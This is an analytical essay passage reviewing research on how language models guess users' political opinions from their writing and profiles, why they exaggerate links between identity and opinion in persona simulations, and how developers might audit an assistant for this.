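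A question can also reveal a lot about the user without being the most useful one to ask. "Are you a conservative?" would tell the assistant a little about dozens of opinions. But even if the answer gave the user's exact left-right score, the assistant would still be wrong about the user's opinion on insurance a third of the time. Asking about insurance directly would cut that to 23%. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. Whether to ask about the food or the wood of the table depends on what the picture is for. For a furniture catalog, the assistant would ask about the table. They trained a small model to ask the questions that recovered most of what simulated users had left out. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced images closer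 to what people wanted, with fewer questions and in less time.

An assistant can also answer first and let the user correct it if it is wrong. OpenAI instructs its models, in guidelines reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), to usually attempt an answer unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the request is too unclear. Instead of asking a trivial question, an assistant may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. On household tasks, its method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the method often calculated that asking first had no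 benefit.

This argument is weaker for politics. Someone who gets the wrong flight will notice, but someone who gets an explanation of public insurance that leads with taxes and government control may not realize that other users get a different one. If the assistant guesses, it should at least say what it has assumed. A question about politics takes only a few seconds to answer, but a user who wanted to know about deductibles may find it intrusive. The problems with guessing and with asking are both reasons to give a neutral answer when one would be enough.

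It is uncertain whether developers can teach this skill in general. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small model to imitate a Bayesian program that wrote down its current beliefs and then asked the question expected to give it the most information. One task was to recommend a film after ten questions about which of two films a simulated user preferred. Before training, the model's recommendations ranked about halfway down the user's list on average, no better than picking at random, and afterward they ranked in the top tenth. But the skill barely carried over to a task the model hadn't trained on. Qiu and colleagues' models did apply what they had learned from flights to hotels and online shopping, but those tasks are much more alike than Li and colleagues' tasks, which were recommending films, decoding circuits and guessing words. An assistant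 that has learned to ask good questions about flights may therefore need separate training to ask good questions about opinions on health insurance.

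## How well language models guess a user's views

The hit rates calculated so far assume a guesser that knows exactly how strongly opinions correlate, but language models have to learn this from their training text. An assistant that has read the letter about guns could try to guess whether the user is a Republican, wants a public insurance plan, or likes country music. Researchers have tested models on all three and found them fairly good at naming a party but much worse at guessing single opinions and tastes.

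### Naming a party

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave language models people's online writing and asked whether the writer was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. The writers included 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party on the site and 1,992 Reddit users who had written well-liked comments in one of two political communities, r/Conservative and r/democrats. For the Reddit users, the researchers used only their comments from elsewhere on Reddit, on subjects from cars to health.

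They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their measure of success is macro F1. For each party, F1 combines how often a guess of that party is right with how many of the party's supporters the model finds, and macro F1 averages the two parties. On a scale from 0 to 100, tossing a coin would score about 50 here. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
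|---|---|---|
| One text on a non-political subject | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| A user's non-political texts, pooled | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| A user's political texts, pooled | 75.0 | 82.9 |

One text is weak evidence, but pooling many texts helps for the same reason averaging survey answers does. Pooling works best when the model ignores texts without clues to the writer's party. GPT-4o rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its guesses were close to chance at the lowest rating and scored above 80 at the highest. The pooled scores in the table use only the texts it was most confident about, which on Debate.org were about 30% of each user's non-political texts. In a separate test on Reddit, a simple majority vote over a user's non-political texts raised the score from 60.6 to 64.2, while giving confident guesses more weight raised it to 69.3.

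For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained several conventional classifiers, which are simpler programs that learn from examples labeled with the writer's party. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best classifier scored 61.2, about the same as GPT-4o. On pooled Reddit texts, the best classifier scored 61.9, while GPT-4o scored 69.3 in the same test. GPT-4o needed no labeled examples, so anyone with access to a chatbot can now make such guesses. Lee and colleagues consider this a serious privacy risk.

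Some of the "non-political" writing was political. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o sort Reddit communities by subject, and it put MarchAgainstNazis under society and climateskeptics under science. After they used another program to remove texts that looked political, GPT-4o's pooled score on the remaining Reddit texts was 72.2, which is lower than 79.9 but still well above chance.

The test was also easier than an assistant's task because everyone in it supported one of the two parties, and the Reddit users did so in public. The models couldn't label anyone as independent or uninterested in politics, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would do with ordinary users.

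### Why tastes reveal politics

Some subjects reveal more about people's views than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o guessed people's party almost as well from their arguments about religion (74.2) as from their arguments about politics. Science and health were fairly informative, while sports, music, fashion and movies were less so. Even in the less informative subjects, some words were useful clues, and GPT-4o was more confident about Reddit texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. It was also more confident when texts mentioned abortion or the minimum wage. Both sides mention these about equally often, so it must also have been using what people wrote about them.

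People's tastes and politics often go together. American liberals tend to prefer blues, reggae and jazz, while conservatives prefer gospel and country and often feel that a child could make modern art, according to DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015). *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, their article, draws on 22,572 correlations from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Much of the connection between lifestyle and politics remained after accounting for traits such as schooling, class and ethnicity.

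DellaPosta and colleagues suggest that tastes and opinions spread together through social circles, because people spend time with others like them and influence one another to become more alike. In their computer simulation, people repeatedly adopted the opinions of similar neighbors, and opinions with no natural connection ended up bundled together. Even tiny differences between demographic groups grew into large ones. The simulation is evidence that social influence could produce these bundles, but not that it did so in real life.

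*The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (Mutz and Rao, 2018) reports a survey of about 1,050 American coffee drinkers in which 16% of liberals and 9% of conservatives said they would order a latte. Controlling for income, gender or the number of coffee shops nearby didn't change the link between ideology and lattes. The link almost disappeared when Mutz and Rao controlled for nationalism, measured by questions such as whether American culture is superior to others. They suggest that nationalists avoid the drink because its name sounds foreign.

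DellaPosta and colleagues had doubted that a liking for foreign things could explain liberal tastes in general, since liberals also like home-grown New Age spirituality. Both accounts could be right, because a liking for foreign things could explain why liberals drink lattes without explaining their interest in New Age spirituality. If social circles are the main cause, however, a person's tastes are mostly evidence of who their friends are. An assistant that inferred views from tastes could easily be wrong about a user who disagrees with their friends.

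The coffee figures also show that a single taste reveals little about someone's politics. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, 64% of those who prefer lattes would be liberals. But most people on both sides prefer something else, so guessing "liberal" for latte drinkers and "conservative" for everyone else would be right just 53.5% of the time. Guessing tastes from politics is no better, since an assistant that recommended lattes to liberals would be wrong about 84% of them. A model can estimate someone's politics by combining dozens of their tastes, but it can't work out which of those tastes they have from their politics alone.

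Lifestyles may not have become more political over time. *Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) measured how well a program could tell liberals from conservatives by what they bought, watched and read. It used thousands of survey questions a year, on subjects as specific as mustard brands. The differences between the two groups in these habits stayed roughly constant from the 1990s into the 2010s. But from the 1970s to 2016, social attitudes became a better guide to whether someone was liberal or conservative.

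### Guessing one opinion at a time

To help the user with the gun letter, an assistant needs to know their view of a public insurance plan, and their party is only a clue to that. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine open models guess single opinions, again using Debate.org. Members' votes on the site's debates show whether they agreed with claims such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The researchers sorted each of 5,775 users' opinions by date, showed the models the oldest 80%, an average of about 16 per user, and had them guess the rest. They removed earlier opinions that closely resembled one in the test so that the models couldn't copy an answer.

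In some tests, the models also received the user's profile, which could include age, sex, education, income, and political and religious outlook. The table shows the average macro F1 score of the nine models.

| What the models knew | All subjects | Politics | Religion | Sports | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| The profile | 56.0 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
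| Earlier opinions | 56.5 | 56.8 | 62.3 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Both | 57.8 | 58.5 | 65.7 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

The profile helped most with politics and religion, partly because it contained information closely related to those topics. For example, a user who lists their religious outlook as agnostic has nearly said whether they agree that there is a God. A profile with only age, sex and income would presumably have helped less.

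On sports and entertainment, a user's earlier opinions helped the models more than the profile did, and adding the profile to those opinions made the guesses slightly worse. These topics are the study's closest test of non-political tastes, and the models did only a little better than chance on them. For entertainment and music, guesses based on the profile alone were worse than guesses made with no information, though the music figures come from only 144 opinions.

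The nine models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better. The largest, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored highest, with 63.5 when it had both the profile and the earlier opinions. That is close to the 63% an ideal guesser would get from ten answers on other issues, based on the shares from Lauderdale and colleagues, though voting on debates is quite different from answering a survey.

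People who join a debating website are also unusual. They probably hold stronger opinions than most people, which should make them easier to predict, but they also vote on claims surveys wouldn't ask about, such as whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess. The data end in 2018. Malone and colleagues didn't test people on the same task, so we don't know whether a human reader would have guessed better.

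### Which of a person's opinions help

A demographic profile isn't enough to guess a person's views. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of people in Pew Research Center surveys and found that even those with the same sex, age, race, education, income, region, citizenship and marital status often disagreed.

Hwang and colleagues also compared people with the same ideology, counting two people as having similar opinions on a topic if at least about 70% of their answers matched. On questions about political views, 38% of pairs with the same ideology had similar opinions, compared with 16% of all pairs. On guns, the figures were 53% and 45%, so sharing an ideology made less difference. They emphasize that about 80% of pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies, but this is close to what chance would produce, since about 84%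 of all pairs had different ideologies.

The researchers then asked an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to predict people's exact answers to multiple-choice questions. It was right 43% of the time with no information about the person, and 47% with a profile of their demographics and ideology. Without the profile, three of the person's earlier answers, chosen for their similarity to the question, raised accuracy to 51%. The profile and the eight most relevant answers together gave the best result, 54%. The same profile with up to 16 earlier answers, regardless of relevance, gave only 51%, so an assistant should choose which memories to use rather than load them all.

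Adding eight of a person's earlier answers on the same topic to the profile raised accuracy from 51% to 63% for questions about guns, but only from 51% to 52% for questions about political views. A person's party and ideology may already provide most of the information that their other political answers could add.

An earlier opinion can also mislead a model. One Black Democrat in the data said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. With only this person's profile, the model correctly guessed that they supported the Black Lives Matter movement. When it was also given their answer about LGBT rights, it wrongly guessed that they didn't. Support for the two causes usually goes together, and the model's second guess followed that pattern.

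*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) tested whether knowing one of a person's opinions helps a model guess their others. The study used data from 564 Americans who had rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Statements that people tended to answer alike formed nine clusters, including one about ghosts and the supernatural and one about partisan subjects such as climate change, unions and the budget deficit. The researchers asked four models to guess a person's ratings from that person's demographics and their rating of one other statement.

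Adding an opinion from the same cluster made the guesses more accurate, but adding one from another cluster generally didn't. Averaged over the nine clusters, the older ChatGPT model's typical error was 1.70 points with demographics alone, 1.67 with an unrelated opinion and 1.34 with a related one. Much of that improvement came from the supernatural cluster, where including a person's view on whether people can talk to the dead cut the model's error on the other beliefs by half, from 2.58 to 1.26.

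In the partisan cluster, the models received the person's opinion on whether states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths, much as an assistant might after reading the letter about guns. That opinion reduced ChatGPT's error on the other partisan statements only from 1.41 to 1.34, and GPT-4o mini's from 1.19 to 1.15. An opinion from an unrelated cluster made all four models' guesses about the partisan statements worse. These statements are claims of fact rather than policies, and the models are now old, but the result fits the survey evidence that opinions on guns are only loosely linked to opinions on other issues.

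### What a long interview adds

Newer models can use much more information about a person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. Participants then took the General Social Survey and other tests twice, two weeks apart. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions, excluding those that overlapped with the interview or with one another.

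| What Claude Opus 5.5 knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |

Guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time. Demographics therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point, even for a frontier model. Other recent work also suggests that better models don't make up for limited information about a user. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models, including a Claude Sonnet, and none beat a simple lookup based on demographics. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly predicted only about 40% of 277,500 survey answers from demographic profiles, though on a different set of questions.

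Training didn't help much either when the model had little information about a person. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2% with demographics.

An assistant may not need two hours of conversation to guess a user's views. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the gain over predictions from demographics. Bullet-point summaries did nearly as well as full transcripts, with 68.7% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. The researchers estimated that the interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

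The interview and survey answers also improved predictions of personality, but not of how people shared money in economic games. For the games, even the combined information did no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

The results are harder to interpret because participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% accuracy from an earlier, interview-based version of the study was calculated this way. By the same measure, the best result in the table would be 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%.

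A model can predict people's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time. Two of their answers will agree about 79% of the time, but a model that always predicted their usual answer would be right 88% of the time. A score of 92% on this measure can therefore leave considerable room for improvement.

The best evidence of a person's view is usually what they have already said on the same question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines how individuals' answers differ from the average answer to each question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions explained about 32% of the variation in these differences, while guesses by GPT-4.1-mini, which hadn't seen those answers, explained about 6%. A newer model given a full interview would probably do better than GPT-4.1-mini. Still, the result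 fits the earlier calculation that one direct answer is better evidence than any number of answers on other issues.

### Why knowing the party doesn't settle the opinion

Both studies of Debate.org tested the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, it scored about 65 at naming a user's party from their pooled arguments. In Malone and colleagues' tests, it never scored above 54 at guessing single opinions, even when given the user's earlier opinions and stated politics. The comparison is rough because the two studies gave the model different material, but guessing single opinions seems harder.

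Part of the difference arises because a model can pool clues about a person's party from almost anything they write, so its guess improves as it reads more. A thousand messages about cars and music may show which party someone supports, but not that they have wanted a public health insurance plan since a relative fell ill.

Even when a model guesses party fairly accurately, its best guess about an opinion can be the same for users of both parties. Suppose it identifies the right party for 80% of users, about as well as GPT-4o did with pooled Reddit texts, and its mistakes are unrelated to users' views on health care. In the Pew survey, 90% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans thought the government was responsible for health coverage. About 80% of the users the model labels Democrats would then hold that view, as would about 51% of those it labels Republicans, because some of them are Democrats.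 Since both figures are above half, the model's best guess for either group is that a user holds the view.

The better guess is then "yes" for both groups. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, that guess is right 65.5% of the time, the same as if the model had never guessed anyone's party. Even if the model identified every user's party correctly, its accuracy would rise only to the 75% calculated earlier. An assistant with a long chat history would therefore do better to look for anything the user has said about health care than to infer their party from the rest.

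## How language models exaggerate the links between identity and opinion

A model can wrongly predict a user's view of public insurance because it has too little information about the user. It can also make this mistake by treating the information it has, such as a letter about guns, as much better evidence about insurance than it is. This second error is called over-constraint, and it occurs when a model links opinions more strongly than they are linked among real people.

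Most of the evidence comes from persona prompting, which means telling a language model who a person is and asking it to answer as that person. Researchers take the profiles of people who answered a survey, have a model answer the same questions for each profile, and compare the model's answers with the people's.

### How much stronger the links are

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models play the respondents of three American surveys. In the first, 622 online workers answered 14 questions on climate policy, taxes, veterans' care and two other subjects. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people's answers to questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and redistribution. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

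Each profile listed the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, simulated the respondents to all three surveys. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol simulated only the respondents to the 14-question survey.

Bang and colleagues compared the simulated public with the real one in four ways. They averaged the correlations between answers on different subjects, ignoring whether each was positive or negative. They measured the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and how widely answers spread within a party. They calculated the share of the variation in answers that party explains. The table shows each simulated result divided by the result for real people, so a perfect simulation would score 1 on every measure.

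| Simulated public relative to real people | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different subjects | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

Chance differences between samples are far too small to explain this. When Bang and colleagues compared two groups of real people from the same survey, the ratios fell between 0.98 and 1.20.

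How much the ratios matter depends on the correlation among people. Suppose people's answers on two unrelated issues correlate at 0.14, as the shares from Lauderdale and colleagues imply. Exaggerating that correlation by a factor of 4.6 gives 0.64. If the correlation really were 0.64, guessing one answer from the other would be right 72% of the time, but at 0.14 it would be right only about 54% of the time. The last row of the table makes the exaggeration look larger because it compares explained variation, which is the square of a correlation. In terms of correlations, the models overstate the link between party and opinion by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.7.

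GPT-6.1-Sol comes out worst on every measure, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, while the open models answered each question separately. A model that can see its earlier answers may keep its later ones consistent with them, so the comparison doesn't establish that stronger models exaggerate more.

Over-constraint also goes beyond an exaggerated gap between the parties, as Gemma apparently tied opinions together too tightly even among people who support the same party. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to each question until every party's totals were right, using figures that pollsters routinely publish. In the 14-question survey, the opinions Gemma simulated on different subjects were still twice as correlated as real people's, and Qwen's were 1.2 times as correlated.

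### Why randomness is a poor fix

Developers can make simulated people more varied by raising the model's temperature setting, which evens out the probabilities of its possible answers. A temperature of 2 reduces an 80% chance of picking "agree" over "disagree" to 67%. Developers can also tell the model that real people often hold mixed views, or give each simulated person an invented life story.

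All of these can lower the correlations between opinions without making the simulated people any more realistic. Because noise weakens correlations, a model could link stable opinions at 0.5, twice the 0.25 calculated earlier for people, and still match the 0.14 between real survey answers if its answers were half as reliable as people's. A developer who checked only the correlations would find no error.

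The difference shows up in test-retest reliability, which can be measured because people in the 14-question survey answered the same questions again ten days later. With Qwen, the usual remedies brought the correlations between opinions on different subjects down to roughly the human level or below, but reliability was only 33–59% of the human figure. Real people switched sides on an issue 8.1% of the time, while simulated people did so 15–18% of the time. When Bang and colleagues forced most of these personas to answer as consistently as real people, the correlations rose to 1.6–1.9 times the human level.

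Some of this randomness was there from the start, since Qwen's plain profiles had only about half the human reliability. Gemma and GPT-6.1-Sol were much more reliable. Raising the temperature barely affected Gemma, and when it was told to expect mixed views, its opinions were still 1.7 times as correlated as real people's. For those two models, the usual remedies fail simply because they leave most of the over-constraint in place.

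The instruction narrowed the gap between the parties, but it backfired by making the members of each party more alike, in every survey and with every model. Perhaps the models moved everyone toward moderate answers rather than giving people mixed views.

### Giving simulated people steady disagreements

Bang and colleagues propose a remedy that makes simulated people differ from their party in lasting ways. It adds randomly chosen details to each profile, without using the real person's answers, and then adjusts how the model uses those details.

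1. Each person gets a level of political engagement. A quarter follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do.
2. Each person gets priorities among six values, such as tradition, security and personal success. These are unrelated to party, so they give people in different parties something in common.
3. On each subject, the profile may say that the person is somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative than people who share their general politics. The most engaged people get no such departures. The moderately engaged get them on about half of all subjects, and the least engaged on about four in five. This builds in Converse's view that ideological consistency belongs mostly to the politically engaged.
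4. The program reads the model's probabilities for each answer and sharpens them, which is the opposite of raising the temperature. A 60–40 preference becomes about 94–6, so the person nearly always gives the same answer.
5. Finally, it adjusts the answers to match published totals, for the whole public or for each party.

Bang and colleagues scored each method by the total difference between its simulated correlations and the real ones. On the 14-question survey, two groups of real people differed by 1.10, so even a perfect simulation would have about that much error. With Qwen answering at 90% of human reliability, the new method had an error of 1.65, and the best alternative had 2.15. The new method therefore removed about half of the alternative's error above 1.10. It also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of open model and survey, though in one of them the advantage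 could easily be chance.

Most of the improvement came from the steady departures from the party line. Without them, the error rose from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. Profiles that described hobbies and routines instead did much worse, so merely adding detail didn't help. Giving the departures mainly to less engaged people made the answers more reliable but slightly increased the error. These results fit the survey evidence that much of what looks like noise in public opinion is stable personal opinion.

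The method has clear limits. With Gemma, the simulated people changed sides only 0.4% of the time, which is far too rarely. Bang and colleagues couldn't sharpen GPT-6.1-Sol's answers because its probabilities aren't available. The method helped that model when they matched only the public's totals, but did worse than an alternative when they matched each party's totals. GPT-6.1-Sol also tended to apply a stated departure from the party line to every question on the same subject, such as every question about taxes.

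Simulated people also remained too easy to persuade. News-style messages about crime, health care and other subjects moved real people's views on spending by 0.10 standard deviations. They moved Qwen's plain personas by 0.64 and the improved personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

The more basic limit for an assistant is that the departures are random. They can make a group look realistic, but the assistant can't use them to determine whether the user with the gun letter is one of the conservatives who want a public plan.

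### When identity explains too much

*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures the same exaggeration one trait at a time, using the General Social Survey and World Values Survey data from 63 countries. For each trait, such as political views or education, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, both for real people and for a model.

Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, the real figure is about 10%, and the models' figures are between 60% and 69%. On whether government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, the share of real people at one end of the scale varied by less than 5 percentage points across education levels, compared with 74 points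 in a model's answers.

These are extreme cases. On the American questions, the median excess was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. It was no smaller for the more capable models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Treating identity as so informative didn't help the models predict what individuals think. On the American questions, the best model only matched the 58.9% accuracy of guessing the most common answer among people with the same traits. A simple regression on those traits reached 62.2%. On the international questions, guessing the most common answer was right 39% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

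A developer could easily miss all this, because most models, when asked for probabilities instead of single answers, came close to the overall share of Americans who chose each option.

### Groups that are flatter and further apart

Earlier work on language models mostly raised the opposite worry, that they flatten groups. Angelina Wang and colleagues, for example, found that models reduce the variation within identity groups. Both findings can be true, because a model can understate the differences among people in the same group while exaggerating the differences between groups.

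Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and their supporters' average answers to a question are one point apart on a seven-point scale. Within each party, answers have a standard deviation of 2. The variance between the parties is 0.25 (half the gap, squared) and the variance within them is 4, so party explains 0.25/4.25 of the total variance, or about 6%.

| What the model gets wrong | Share of variation that party explains |
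|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| It halves the spread within each party | 20% |
| It doubles the gap between the parties | 20% |
| Both | 50% |

A model can therefore make party look over three times as important just by understating the spread of opinion within each party, even if it gets both parties' averages right. The models that Bang and colleagues tested understated that spread and also exaggerated the gap between the averages. GPT-6.1-Sol more than doubled the gap and cut the spread by more than half.

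### How much comes from asking for a best guess

Some of the reported exaggeration may arise because researchers ask for a single best guess about each person's opinion. Suppose 55% of one party and 45% of the other favor a policy. Even someone who knows these percentages exactly should guess "yes" for everyone in the first party and "no" for everyone in the second. Party then explains 100% of the variation in the guesses but only 1% of the variation in people's real opinions.

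The most striking figures in *When Synthetic Users Fail* could partly reflect this, because one of its prompts asks for a single predicted answer. But the Claude models exaggerated about as much on the American questions when they gave a probability for each option, so best guesses don't seem to be the whole explanation. The Qwen and Gemma results are the strongest evidence against that explanation, because Bang and colleagues drew those models' answers at random from their stated probabilities.

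The objection applies more strongly to *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025), which tests a task closer to an assistant's. Ma and Powell collected ratings of 64 statements from 376 Americans. They then told GPT-4o how someone had rated one statement, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and asked how that person would rate another. The real correlations between statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with many near zero, but the correlations in GPT-4o's predictions clustered near −1 and 1.

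An accurate forecaster could produce much the same pattern. Suppose people's actual ratings of two statements correlate at 0.3, and both sets of ratings have an average of 3 and the same spread. For people who rated one statement 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the expected ratings of the other are 2.4, 2.7, 3, 3.3 and 3.6. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which correlate with the original ratings at 0.89. The correlation is higher because the forecasts leave out all the variation among people who gave the same first answer.

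Ma and Powell's other results are more favorable to GPT-4o. The model was good at identifying which opinions go together: its correlations between opinions correlated at 0.77 with the real ones. Given eight of a person's most similar answers, it predicted the exact next answer 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same survey. Much of the problem may be that language models get the direction of the links right but overestimate their strength.

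*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) found both errors outside party politics. The study had seven models answer questions as 277 professional philosophers, using details such as each person's specialism. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points.

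The models always gave their most likely answer, so the best-guess problem could explain part of the exaggeration. Some of the strong links were also accurate. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion do believe in God, as GPT-5.1 predicted.

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared real and simulated survey answers about whether people believe false claims and would share them. Across two American surveys and one South Korean one, the correlation between belief and willingness to share was 0.34 to 0.61 in real answers and 0.74 to 0.96 in simulated ones. People's profiles explained 4–23% of the variation in real answers and 58–87% in simulated ones. However, Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models before calculating the simulated figures. Averaging removes noise, so it would raise both the correlations and the share of variation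 explained even if each model were realistic on its own.

Researchers can also check whether a model links the right opinions, regardless of how strongly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared the correlations among World Values Survey questions with those in simulated answers. Two random halves of the real data matched almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. Answers from persona prompting scored 0.158, and those from a version of the same model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group scored 0.090.

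Williams and colleagues used one small model and calculated the correlations across the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, so their results are weaker evidence about individuals than they look. Still, the version trained on Reddit posts often gave more varied answers than the real groups did, so models don't inevitably make a group's answers too uniform. But more variety doesn't by itself produce the right links.

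### What might cause it

Language models may exaggerate these links because of the text they learn from. People who follow politics closely presumably write most political text, and their opinions are more closely linked than other people's. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) finds this difference well beyond the United States. In countries where economic and social views are linked at all, the median correlation between them is 0.13 among the least politically interested third of people and 0.36 among the most interested third. A model that learned only from the most interested third would overstate the correlation among the least interested third nearly threefold.

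None of these studies tested this directly, for instance by training a model on text from people who care little about politics. Choi and colleagues did search an open model's training data, and found 187 passages that connected misinformation with personal traits, often attitudes such as trust in science. Such attitudes also appeared often in models' explanations of their answers, but the person's social circle, which helped predict what real people said, seldom did. Choi and colleagues point out that these findings don't establish a cause.

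Another possible cause is the later training on people's choices that turns a model into an assistant. This training could favor typical, coherent answers. The best test would compare a model before and after the training, but Bang and colleagues had no access to the earlier versions of their models.

In a related experiment, Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model to prefer philosophers' actual positions to the opposite ones. Overall, the correlations between its answers became more like those between real philosophers' answers. But its answers also became less varied, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher. So training on preferences can make a model's answers for different people more alike without strengthening the links between opinions. It is unclear whether the training that developers use for assistants has the same effect.

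The instruction to play a role could also contribute. If a short profile mentions that someone is a strong Republican, a model may reasonably assume that this matters for the answer. But role-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the exaggeration. It persisted when the probability prompt in *When Synthetic Users Fail* asked models to consider a person instead of simulating one, though that prompt also changed the form of the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role-play. Choi and colleagues found that rearranging parts of the profile made little difference.

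### A simulated respondent is not a user

The main limitation of this research is that it studies simulated survey respondents. An assistant has to estimate what one real person thinks, usually from their own words, and it can respond without using that estimate. Over-constraint in a simulated public shows that a model can exaggerate the links between identity and opinion when asked to play people, but not that an assistant relies on those links when explaining an insurance plan.

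The error could be smaller in real conversations, where users reveal much more than six facts about themselves. But a result from Bang and colleagues suggests that details about a person's views on one subject may not reduce the error on another. They told Qwen how each person departed from their party on climate, banks and infrastructure, but not on veterans' care or taxes. In Qwen's answers, opinions on those last two subjects were still linked to other opinions 1.53 times as strongly as among real people, compared with 1.55 times when Qwen was told of no departures. If assistants behave the same way, they could still guess that a conservative user who has mentioned several liberal opinions will hold a conservative one on the next subject.

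### A short audit

A developer could test for this directly, with real people's answers and the assistant's own estimates.

1. Recruit at least 400 people who agree to share their opinions on several unrelated subjects, and ask them the same questions again a few weeks later. Include people who rarely follow politics, because they are the ones a model is most likely to misjudge.
2. Give the assistant the kind of evidence it would really have, such as a request for help with a letter about guns. Ask for the probability that the user holds each of the other opinions. A single best guess would make even an accurate assistant look over-constrained.
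3. Reverse the clue, so that the letter now calls for stricter gun laws, and see how far the estimates move. Then compare this with the difference between real people on the two sides. The shares from Lauderdale and colleagues imply a difference of about 9 percentage points for an unrelated issue. If the assistant's estimate moves by 40, it is overstating the link more than fourfold. With 200 people on each side, the real difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is better to average over many pairs of subjects.
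4. Compare the assistant's accuracy with that of simpler methods, such as giving everyone the most common answer, looking up people with similar traits, and a regression on people's other answers. For simulated respondents, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people give each answer and how the answers correlate. A language model that can't beat it adds nothing to the correlations already in the survey data.
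5. Repeat the questions in new conversations, with different wording and the options in reverse order. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversing the options changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers, compared with 1–3% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. If the developer also tests the assistant on simulated users, their test-retest reliability should be close to that of the people in step 1.
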